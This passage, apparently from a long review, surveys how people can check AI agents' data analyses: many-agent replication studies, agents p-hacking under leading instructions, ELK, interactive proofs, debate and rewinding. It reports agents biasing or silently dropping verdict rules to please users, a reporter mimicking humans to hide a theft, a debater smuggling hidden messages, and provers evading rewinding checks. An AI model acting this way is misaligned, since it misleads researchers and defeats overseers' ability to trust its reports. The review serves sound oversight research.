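Balaji and colleagues instead built a list of decisions from the analyses themselves. They had language models read the code of 204 agent analyses and 19 human ones, group decisions that did the same thing, and identify the alternatives. Two choices count as alternatives if one analyst could not sensibly make both in the same analysis. This yielded 3,946 individual decisions and 317 points where analysts could choose differently. Seventeen of these points came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and substantially divided the analysts.

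These 17 choices predicted only 26% of the variation in the verdicts of analyses not used to fit the prediction, and 3% of the variation in the estimated odds ratios. The most influential choice was how to calculate the uncertainty around the estimate, which can turn a significant result into an insignificant one without changing the estimate. Only about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code could be recovered from their reports, and about 53% for the human teams, so a checker who reads either kind of report without the code will miss many decisions.

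Gao and Xiao use four agents to test the different ways a published study's data could reasonably be analysed. The first lists the options, the second rejects the unsound ones, the third runs the remaining combinations, and the fourth checks the code. They applied this to ten published papers, at a typical cost of $56 each. For two papers, no combination supported the published conclusion with statistical significance. The highest share that did was 78%, for one of the two outcomes in another paper. This method is much more efficient than running hundreds of agents until they happen to choose the same options, but it can't test an option that no agent proposes.

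### Whether users can lead agents to p-hack

Rewolinski and colleagues cite *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that agents need safeguards to stop people from using them to p-hack. Bertran and colleagues cite it as evidence that language models may adjust an analysis to suit what the researcher seems to want.

Bertran and colleagues tested this with five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as true. The other two told the agent to search for the analysis that most favoured the hypothesis. The more extreme of these told it to do whatever was necessary and not to mention this in its report. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most extreme instructions than under the sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the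 programming question.

Telling the agent what to expect made much less difference. The sanity checks agree, since the five supposedly harmless changes, including the leading sentences, accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation in answers. So an agent probably won't p-hack just because its user expects a certain result. Instructions to find support are far more dangerous, and the audit only partly protected against them. It rejected 57% of the analyses under the most extreme instructions, compared with 23% under neutral ones, but those that passed still favoured the hypothesis more often.

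A dishonest user can p-hack without the agent's cooperation. If an honest agent supports a hypothesis in one run out of five, someone who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one favourable report. Each report might survive an audit, because the p-hacking would consist of deleting the other nine. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the full range of results along with the exact instructions. Readers would also need some assurance that the range was complete.

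In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave the immigration question to Claude Code and Codex, with 20 runs each. An instruction to confirm the hypothesis substantially changed Claude Code's verdicts without a comparable change in its estimates, but had little effect on Codex. Vaughan (2026), in the blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias*, reports that the share of Claude Code's verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. According to Vaughan, the agent left out its rule for reaching a verdict rather than relaxing it.

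A researcher can prevent this kind of distortion fairly easily by writing the rule down beforehand and having an ordinary program apply it. The rule might be that the hypothesis counts as supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. The agent could still choose an analysis that makes the estimates negative, but it could no longer ignore them.

Vaughan also describes a test in which agents judged whether published studies could be reproduced. A prompt that encouraged confirmation raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible studies from 62.1% to 74.1% but lowered its accuracy on irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%. Someone who tested the prompt only on reproducible studies would have thought it improved Codex's judgment.

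### When copies of a model agree

Copies of one language model can share blind spots, so agreement among 100 of them is weaker evidence than agreement among 100 independent people. Statisticians have a formula for how much a set of related measurements is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and 100 runs count as 100 independent runs. If ρ is only 0.1, they count as about nine, and adding more runs can never raise that above ten. If every run makes the same error, ρ is 1 and the extra runs add nothing. None of these studies estimates ρ for agents' errors. Researchers would need questions with known answers to do that, and the studies used questions on which even experts disagree.

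Some evidence suggests that it could be substantial. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated trends by fitting a straight line with ordinary least squares. In the human study, 58% of the teams had used a method based on relative changes, which no agent chose. This may be partly because the instructions asked for an average change per year. But even models from the same company tended to use different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents based on Claude Sonnet used one family of statistics, while all of those based on Claude Opus used another.

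Gao and Xiao also ran 35 Codex agents on the same task, and 34 of them measured trading volume in shares. The middle half of the Codex estimates spanned only 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. A user who ran only Codex would have thought it clear that trading volume had fallen. The Claude agents' disagreement was more informative because it showed that the answer depended on what "volume" meant.

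Alizadeh and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that Codex used about as wide a variety of methods as human teams, and Claude Code nearly three times as wide. Much of Claude Code's advantage was in quantity, with its 20 runs producing 1,058 statistical models, compared with 359 from Codex and 342 from 20 of the human teams. An agent that tries many variations may still miss the approach that most people would choose. Both agents also produced a narrower range of results than people did on one outcome, a scale that combined several survey questions. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the agents tended to combine the same questions, while the human teams chose questions based on different theories.

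The agents' estimates were mostly similar to those of the human teams. But the agents could search the web, and the human study is well known, so some may have read about the expected answer before they started. The human teams also had web access, but they weren't being compared with an already published result.

Human analysts also share blind spots, because they take the same courses and read the same journals. When three data scientists scored the 29 human football reports on the same scale as the agents' answers, 76% of the reports came out as a yes, compared with 86% of the agents' analyses. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agents' scores clustered around 70 and 40. Gao and Xiao suggest using models from several companies, which should help, but those models are trained on many of the same textbooks.

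### Conclusions without a usable negative control

Rewolinski and colleagues say that stability is necessary but not sufficient, because an agent may be consistently biased. The negative control removes some of these biases, such as a habit of always saying yes, but it doesn't help with a bias that depends on a real pattern in the data.

Suppose an agent concludes that new stations push up rents, when the railway actually chose districts that were already expensive. Stations and rents are correlated in the real data, so the agent answers yes every time it sees that data. Shuffling the columns removes the correlation, so the agent answers no on the control. The false conclusion therefore passes both checks, with an overlap near zero. The question about instructors' beauty had the best overlap, 0.000, but this can't show whether students reward beauty itself or something that often accompanies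 it, such as youth.

A better control would keep the other differences between districts and remove only the effect of the station. Shuffling can't produce such data, but it sometimes exists, as with rents from ten years before anyone planned the station. If the agent's method also found that the station raised those rents, the method would be wrong. This is called a placebo test. Gao and Xiao applied one to a published paper whose conclusion had held up in 91 of 192 combinations of choices, and only one of the 91 passed. Designing a placebo test requires understanding the claim well enough to know what the supposed cause could not have affected, which may be impossible with an unfamiliar concept.

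Scrambling the data cannot confirm a claim that something is absent. If an agent reports that no record in an archive mentions a certain drug, it should give the same answer for a scrambled archive, so a correct answer and a failure to look would both produce an overlap near 1. The five datasets that failed both checks are ambiguous in the same way, since there may have been no effect or the agent may have been unable to find it. To tell these cases apart, the checker can run a positive control by planting a few mentions of the drug and seeing whether the agent finds them. The checker must know what to plant, though, so the test would be of little use for a pattern nobody has thought of.

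Some conclusions concern a single case, such as Claude's finding about the viral DNA. Part of that finding was that the sequence contains repeats, and a scrambled sequence would be a reasonable control for that. But there is no control for the idea that the repeats and the two neighbouring genes form a working system. Scrambling the DNA would destroy the repeats whether or not they did anything, so only laboratory experiments can settle the question.

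A control can also be too easy to recognise. Shuffling every column separately may produce rows that make no sense, such as a four-year-old with a driving licence. An agent that notices this might conclude that the data are meaningless and answer no, yet still find effects that aren't there in noisy data that look normal. Rewolinski and colleagues list more realistic controls as future work. For now, shuffling only the outcome column would keep the rest of each row believable.

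These checks favour conclusions that an agent reaches often. If the agent notices a real pattern in only two of 100 runs, the average hardly changes and the dataset fails the Yes check. This is usually sensible, because a rare answer is usually a mistake. But an interpretation beyond human ability might at first be rare even among an agent's own runs, and the checker could not tell it from an error using the reruns alone.

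## Theory of what a weak checker can establish

When reruns can't settle whether an agent's conclusion is right, a checker could question the agent about it. Theorists have worked out some conditions under which the answers would be useful, and the main obstacle they have found is in training a system to give such answers.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many locks and machines while the owner watches through a camera. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera's picture and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video is rated best. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them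 only by their videos. The video would show a diamond on its pedestal if the actions stopped a thief, but also if they let the thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera.

To predict the second video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the photograph somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They consider training another component, the reporter, to reveal it by answering questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, so the training data would consist of simple scenes, including thefts that anyone could spot.

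Two different reporters would fit these data perfectly. A direct translator puts the predictor's internal information into words. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The two agree in simple scenes, because people believe the truth there. They disagree only when something has fooled the camera, and then the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Training on more simple scenes therefore can't separate them. If people mislabel some of the training data, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

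The same thing could happen with data analysis. Suppose a company trains a model to explain patterns in DNA, using questions that biologists can already answer. The model could score well by reporting what the data show or by reporting what a biologist would conclude from them. These two approaches would give different answers only on questions that biologists cannot answer.

One proposed remedy is for AI assistants to help people do science until they understand far more of what the predictor represents. People could then correctly label scenes that would once have fooled them, and a reporter that simulated an uninformed person would get those scenes wrong. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but object that the science might take too much computing. The predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, the automatic adjustment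 of a network's numbers to reduce its errors, and nothing guarantees that even automated science can reach the same knowledge with a similar amount of computing. For example, training a better version of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computing than training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. In that case, the predictor would still represent some things that nobody understood. A reporter that simulated the newly educated people would match all their labels but miss any theft that depended on those things.

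In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for other remedies. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, according to its *ELK prize results*, which also describes a counterexample to each of the main types. One proposal starts with a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, more quickly on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. A direct translator would describe the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, while a human simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. But the predictor might store its information as something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but makes it describe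 a very different world, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

These counterexamples are thought experiments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that will still work on systems far more capable than today's. The counterexamples show that a model could get a perfect score on questions people can check whether or not it is a human simulator, but they don't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators.

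### Proof by questioning

In the vault, people grade answers to questions they have already settled. In an interactive proof, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s, the checker asks questions that the prover can answer reliably only if its claim is true.

Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts both balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks his friend whether he swapped them. The friend will be right every time if the balls differ in colour, but can only guess if they are identical. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

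This procedure has the two properties that define an interactive proof. It is complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim, and sound, meaning no prover, however clever, can convince the checker of a false claim except with a small probability. The man can therefore check the claim without trusting his friend or learning to see red.

However, he has established only that his friend can tell the balls apart. A friend who had noticed a scratch on one of them would pass just as easily. Similarly, radiologists can confirm that a network identifies a patient's race from an X-ray without learning which features it uses.

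The man also knows the correct answer from his coin, and his friend doesn't. Most people who check data analyses lack this advantage.

### Checking a model with less data than it takes to build one

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked whether a checker can verify a model with fewer labelled examples than it would need to train one. A labelled example is a case that comes with its correct answer. The prover offers a model, h, from some family of models, H, and the checker should accept it only if:

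L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

Here L(h) is the share of new cases that the model gets wrong, L(H) is the lowest share that any model in the family could achieve, and ε is a small tolerance.

The checker can estimate L(h) by trying the model on fresh examples. If the family contains a perfect model, this is all the checker needs to do. It takes the same number of examples however complicated the family is, whereas training needs more examples for more complicated families. But usually no model is perfect. One that gets 15% of cases wrong might be the best in its family or one of the worst, so the prover also has to show that no other model in the family does much better. This is a claim of absence, like the claim that no record in an archive mentions a drug.

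Some claims of this kind have short proofs. Suppose each rule in the family calls patients ill if the level of a protein in their blood is above a cut-off, with a different cut-off for each rule. The prover claims that every rule misclassifies at least 10% of patients. Its evidence is that 10% of all patients are ill and have levels below 40, while another 10% are healthy and have levels above 60. Any cut-off up to 60 misclassifies the healthy group, and any higher cut-off misclassifies the ill group. The checker can confirm the claim by estimating these two percentages from a sample, without testing each cut-off.

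Goldwasser and colleagues call such evidence a certificate of loss. For a family of rules with many cut-offs, they prove that a checker with a prover's help needs only about the square root of the number of examples it would need to estimate the best possible error alone. They also construct a family for which checking takes about as many examples as learning, so a prover doesn't always help.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) proves a result closer to the problem of finding a few important columns in a huge table. If each model in a family depends on only k yes-or-no columns, the checker needs a number of examples proportional to 2ᵏ, no matter how many columns the table has. When k is 5, that is 32 times a constant. The proof assumes that every combination of values is equally likely, which is rarely true of real tables.

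Gur and colleagues also show that a prover with unlimited computing power could convince a checker that has only a constant number of labelled examples, whatever the family. No real prover has such power, so the useful results are those in which an honest prover can do its part in a reasonable time.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using these methods to verify certain scientific studies with less fresh data than a full replication requires. The fresh data are essential. Cryptographers can already prove that a company ran a training program exactly as promised, but that proof wouldn't reveal whether the company's data were skewed. Even a fully accurate log of an agent's work has the same weakness.

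A certificate of average accuracy is also weak evidence about any one answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) address this problem by training models to prove each answer to a checker. But their approach works only for questions that already have a proof procedure, and nobody has designed one for deciding what a group of genes in a virus does.

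### Two provers and one experiment

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, reduce the checker's work much further by adding a second prover that competes with the first. Their example is a researcher who has to choose between two models that predict how proteins interact. Finding out whether a prediction is correct may require making the proteins, purifying them and imaging them with an electron microscope. The researcher wants to choose a model whose error rate is at most η above that of the better one. If η is 0.01, the costs are roughly as follows, ignoring constants:

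| Arrangement | Correct answers the checker must obtain | Cases the provers must label |
|---|---|---|
| No prover | 10,000 | None |
| One prover | 100, hidden from the prover | 10,000 |
| Two competing provers | 1 | 10,000 |

The first figure comes from ordinary sampling. The random error in an estimated percentage shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so getting the error down to about η takes about 1/η² cases.

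With one prover, the checker sends out 10,000 cases and the prover reports what it claims are the correct answers. The checker has secretly obtained about 1/η of the answers (100 for η = 0.01), chosen at random. If the prover lies about fewer than 1% of the cases, the estimate moves by less than 0.01, so the lies hardly matter. If it lies about more than 1%, the checker will catch it at least 63% of the time with 100 random checks and at least 95% with 300.

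When there are two provers, each reports the answers to all 10,000 cases. At least one prover is honest, and an honest prover is never wrong, so the checker accepts the reports if they are identical. If they differ, the checker picks one case on which they disagree and finds the answer by experiment. The prover that got that case wrong must be dishonest, so the checker discards all of its answers and uses the other's. One experiment is therefore enough, even if the provers disagree about thousands of cases.

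The provers still have to do the other 9,999 experiments unless they already know the answers. Canetti and colleagues reduce this work by noting that only cases where the two models' predictions differ can help to choose between them. If the researcher accepts an error rate of up to 1.1 times that of the better model, plus 0.01, the provers would still run both models on about 10,000 cases, but they would need the correct answers for only about 100.

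Canetti and colleagues also use disagreement to check totals over sets too large for anyone to examine. The method can test a claim that no record in an archive mentions a certain drug. Suppose the archive has 1,048,576 records, and the first prover says that each half contains zero mentions. The second prover picks a half where it says the first is lying. The first prover then makes a claim about each half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, a single record remains, and the checker opens it. If the archive contains a mention and the second prover knows where, it can lead the checker to that record. If there are no mentions, the checker will find none in the record it opens, whichever halves the second prover picked.

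### What the two provers must be like

These guarantees require one prover to be honest, but the checker doesn't need to know which. If both provers are copies of the same model, they may make the same mistake on the same case, and the checker would then see no disagreement and look nothing up. Canetti and colleagues think rewards for exposing an opponent could replace the assumption of honesty, and they mention a related procedure already in commercial use. Rewards wouldn't help with an error that neither prover can recognise.

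The checker must also be able to look up the correct answer for a case of its choice and know how common each kind of case is. Canetti and colleagues prove that without either of these, it needs at least 1/η correct answers (100 in the example), even with two provers.

The provers' work can also become impossible. With an error of 0.01, they need only label a sample. But the researcher might want a model whose error rate is within, say, 10% of the better model's, even if both rates are tiny. The cases that distinguish the models could then be so rare that no sample would contain one, and the provers would have to find them. This work can double with each additional yes-or-no input. Canetti and colleagues prove that no procedure can avoid this for every pair of models, although the provers may be able to avoid it when they know that each model depends on only a few inputs.

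All these methods certify how well a model predicts, not whether it has identified causes. The model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they had asthma matched the hospital's records, so two honest provers would both have supported it. To settle whether a new station raised rents, the checker would have to look up what the same flats would have cost without the station, and no experiment on those flats can now supply that number.

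### Debate and the hidden flaw

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more general form of the same idea in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and each challenges part of the other's argument until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to settle. Chess illustrates why this might work. Nobody can examine every continuation of a game, but if two perfect players disagree about who is winning, a spectator who knows only the rules can find out who is right by watching them play it out.

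*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) summarises a proof by Irving and colleagues that a judge with little time can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE if one debater argues for the truth. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take longer than the age of the universe. The result still holds when some steps depend on human judgement, as long as the judge can ask for that judgement. Experiments are needed to find out how well real people and models judge debates.

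The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, a debater may know that a claim is false but be unable to show the judge where it fails, which is a serious difficulty. Suppose one debater claims that a certain 600-digit number has no factors except 1 and itself. It divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Its opponent may know that this is false, because quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. But to win, the opponent has to say which range contains a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for numbers of this size. If it guesses, it will almost certainly lead the judge to a number that isn't a factor, and the false claim will win.

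This is the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw is too hard for the honest debater to find. The dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is either. In the example, the opponent could show the judge the quick test instead of finding the flaw, but a data analysis with a thousand plausible steps may offer no such shortcut. The judge also can't accept "there is a mistake in there somewhere", because a dishonest debater could say the same about any sound argument.

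Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true, so it doesn't have to identify a false one. If there are a thousand smaller claims and the second debater can't find the flaw, it can give each a 99.9% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the whole argument then has only a 37% chance of being right.

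However, the estimates would need to be extremely precise. If each step had a 99.99% chance, the argument would have a 90% chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have to assume stability, which means roughly that small errors in the estimates can't change the verdict. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent uses. A long chain of reasoning that fails if any one link fails doesn't satisfy the assumption. Many scientific arguments are sturdier because they rest on several kinds of evidence, but the judge would have to know that the argument in question was one of them.

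### Winning with true statements

A debater can be honest about the question being debated and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater correctly argues that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance is the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also form an untested opinion about the maintenance crew.

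Holland and colleagues study this in a mathematical model of debate. One debater works through a long computation and reports a probability at each step. The other may challenge a report that differs too much from its own estimate. The rules must allow small differences because both debaters estimate the probabilities from random samples. The first debater can therefore shift every report slightly in a direction that depends on the hidden message.

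In the version of the model with the largest allowance, a shift of just under 1/2,400 per report has almost no effect on the debater's chance of winning. The amount of information the debater is certain to reveal grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. Ignoring constants, revealing much of the message would take about six million steps, so the proven effect is very weak. An ordinary report on a bridge leaves much more room for choosing what to mention, but the theorem doesn't cover such choices.

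The researchers partly address this by letting the second debater also challenge the average of many reports. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, so a shift that always goes the same way becomes easier to detect. With 100 reports, the smallest detectable shift is about a tenth as large as with one, but the judge has more work to do. Averaging wouldn't stop the debater in the bridge example, because each of its statements is accurate by itself.

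The paper measures how much the transcript reveals about the hidden hypothesis, not how much it misleads anyone. In data analysis, misleading choices are probably the greater concern. For example, an agent asked whether gender affects mortgage approval could answer correctly and still choose graphs that suggest a cause it never tested.

### Questioning one prover many times

Debate relies on at least one honest debater, but Guan and colleagues show how to do without one for certain questions. Their method uses what they call rewinding. A checker who controls the computer can save an AI model's state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question, which the model answers with no memory of the first.

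Suppose an analysis takes the judgements a person would make of a million customer letters and combines them in a long calculation. The prover supplies a claimed judgement for every letter and a claimed result for the calculation. Nobody could read the whole list, so the checker picks a few letters at random and compares the prover's claims with a person's judgement. If the prover could remember earlier questions, it might adjust its later answers to fit them. Rewinding the prover between questions removes that memory, so it has to answer from the list it had already made. The prover must also show that it carried out the calculation correctly, and the checker questions it about this in a similar way.

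This works only if the conclusion is robust, meaning it would stay the same if a small share of the judgements changed. If changing 5% of the judgements can't alter the result, a prover with a false result must have misreported more than 5% of them. A random check of 60 letters would then find at least one misreported judgement about 95% of the time. The conclusion that no letter mentions a certain drug is not robust, since a single letter could overturn it. To check that claim, the checker still needs an honest opponent who can point to the letter.

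Guan and colleagues tested the method on artificial calculations that used a small program for recognising handwritten digits in place of human judgement. In the largest, a direct calculation would have called the program about 67 million times. The checker typically called it about 76 times and finished in an eighth of the time. Doing the whole calculation directly was quicker when it needed fewer than about seven million calls. These figures exclude some preparation that the checker must do once for each type of calculation.

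The guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind. Preventing this is hard with agents, because they normally write files and use other software. The checker would have to restore those files and that software to their earlier state too, and block any outside channel through which the agent could send itself a message.

### Checkers who make mistakes

A computer program can follow one of these procedures without error, but a tired person might not. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) takes this into account. In its version, a person questions a language model about a claim and counts only passed checks as evidence, not persuasive explanations. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough have passed.

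They give the example of a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. The organiser picks one requirement at random, such as a speaker's availability, and compares it with fixed records. If there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates one, each check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the problem. The organiser would need 59 checks to reduce the chance of accepting the bad schedule below 5%. Going through all 20 requirements in order would be quicker.

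More checks also make it harder for a correct schedule to pass. If the model gives a poor answer or the organiser makes a mistake in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule has only a 55% chance of passing all 59. Zhang and colleagues show how to work out whether any number of checks can keep both kinds of error acceptably low, which is impossible for some claims.

Other checks are far more powerful. Suppose a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and gives C as the result. The checker can pick a random column of zeros and ones, r, and see whether A(Br) equals Cr. This takes much less work than multiplying the tables. If even one number in C is wrong, the two sides will differ at least half the time, so five checks, each with a new random column, would miss the error at most 1 time in 32.

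A wrong number in C affects at least half of the possible checks, while a conflict in the schedule affects only one. Much of the skill in designing interactive proofs lies in making each error affect many checks. Guan and colleagues, for example, have the prover encode its work so that a small lie changes a large part of the encoding. Errors in an agent's data analysis don't naturally spread this way. A bad decision to drop flats with no stated floor area might occupy one line of the program, and checks on other lines would never reveal it.

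Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on difficult exam questions, with a second language model as the checker. For some pairs of models but not all, the answers the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the others. No people took part, so the simulations don't measure how often a human checker would make a mistake, which is one of the numbers the theory requires.

### Proofs that a machine can check

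Mathematicians can hand almost all of the checking to a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the program accepts the proof, nobody needs to understand the argument or trust whoever wrote it. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. The company said the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

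People still have to check that the formal statement matches its author's claim. For example, nobody knows whether any odd number is perfect, meaning equal to the sum of its divisors other than itself (6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6). Suppose a model produces a claimed proof that no odd number is perfect, but its formal definition accidentally includes each number among its own divisors. The sum is then too large for any number above 1, and the proof takes one line. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the original problem would remain unsolved.

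Finding this mistake requires reading a definition, which is usually much easier than following a proof of several hundred pages. But in unfamiliar areas of mathematics, a definition may depend on dozens of others, and only a few specialists may be able to tell whether it is right.

A statistician could also put part of a data analysis into Lean. The program could confirm that a certain calculation would give a fair estimate of the effect of railway stations on rents if the railway had chosen the stations' sites at random. Lean couldn't confirm that it had, so someone would have to find out how the railway made its decisions.

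## Experiments with judges who know less than the system they judge

The theory assumes that judges carry out every check correctly or make mistakes at a known rate. Real people skim, get tired and trust confident speakers, so researchers also run experiments to test how well people can judge a system that knows more than they do.

Most of these experiments have the same design. The researchers choose questions that somebody has already answered and recruit judges who can't answer them reliably, because they lack the expertise, the time or a document that contains the answer. A stronger system then helps the judges in some way, and the researchers count how many of their final answers are right. They can compare this with the judges' accuracy without help and with the best accuracy anyone could expect, such as that of experts:

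gap recovered = (accuracy with help − accuracy without help) / (best accuracy − accuracy without help)

If people get 50% of the questions right alone and 70% with help, while experts get 90%, the help has recovered half of the gap.

Two common ways to help the judge are debate, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers and try to refute each other, and consultancy, in which one consultant argues for a single answer and the judge may ask it questions. Consultancy represents the ordinary situation of a person questioning one AI system. But researchers often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, whereas an ordinary system chooses the answer it defends and is often right, so the comparison can make debate look more useful than it is. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a stricter comparison called double consultancy,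 in which the judge reads arguments for both answers but neither consultant sees what the other wrote. If debate still does better, the debaters' attempts to refute each other must be helping.

### Trials from 2022 to 2024

In the timed reading experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could consult an unreliable language model answered substantially more questions correctly than they did unaided, and more than the model did alone. That same year, other researchers tested short debates on the same collection of stories and found no significant benefit.

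Longer debates worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the story but hid it from the judge. When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the researchers estimated that the best possible score was 92.5%. When AI systems argued, the scores were 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. Judges did this well with AI consultants partly because the consultants were bad at defending wrong answers, which is unlikely to be true of current models. The judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure of their verdict on a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

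Khan and colleagues used a similar design in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) and studied why their human judges were wrong in 161 of 953 judgements. Most mistakes in debates happened because the debater with the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. In consultancies, the judges most often failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In 14 cases, they agreed with a wrong consultant who had offered no plausible evidence.

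Kenton, Siegel and colleagues then tested debate with language models as judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). The tasks included mathematics, coding and logic problems, and the judge could see everything. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than before, and it did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly. Much of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from quotations, which showed the judge parts of the hidden story. That benefit should carry over to an archive too large to read, because a debater can point to a record and the checker can open it. The results are less encouraging for patterns that the checker can look at but not recognise.

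### People who start with the wrong belief

People who check a data analysis often have an opinion about the answer before they begin. Rahman and colleagues studied this with claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points.

Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a larger set of trials, with 507 human judgements, for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. One topic was supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks no such aircraft ever existed will tend to get other questions about them wrong too, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market. The researchers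 made sure that about half of the judges started with a false general belief of this kind. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

| What the judges read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate on the question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate on the question, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
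| A debate on the question, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| A debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the first rise was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and it is less impressive than it looks. The judges chose between two statements, so random guessing would be right about half the time, and this group started below that. If the debate had merely confused them into guessing, their score would still have risen to about 50%. Their final score corresponds to 53 correct answers out of 92, and about one group in eleven would do at least that well by guessing.

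The evidence is stronger with the other groups included. The percentages imply that, across the three groups that read a debate on the question they had to answer, the number of correct judges rose from 157 to 190 out of 324, or from 48% to 59%. Guessing would almost never produce 190, even allowing for some overlap between judges in the same discussion group. Debate therefore probably helped, by about ten points, but four in ten judges still got a simple factual question wrong.

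Carro and colleagues found better results when they combined several judges' verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question after reading the debate added nothing. Keeping only the judgements made with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy to 75%, but meant discarding more than 70% of them. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

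No independent expert checked the statements, so a few of the "correct" answers may be wrong. The questions also required knowledge rather than long reasoning. A dispute over whether a supersonic airliner carried passengers is much easier to follow than one over whether an agent should have adjusted rents for district.

### When the judge is a weaker model

People are too slow and expensive to judge most of what AI systems produce, so researchers also test debate with weaker language models as judges. Carro and colleagues got mixed results. When the judges received no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is almost certainly not due to chance. The high starting scores suggest that the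 models already knew many of the facts, so debate could add little and could lower their accuracy a lot.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest why debate helps some judges and not others. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a second copy of that model says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with a consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. They scored judges by giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own.

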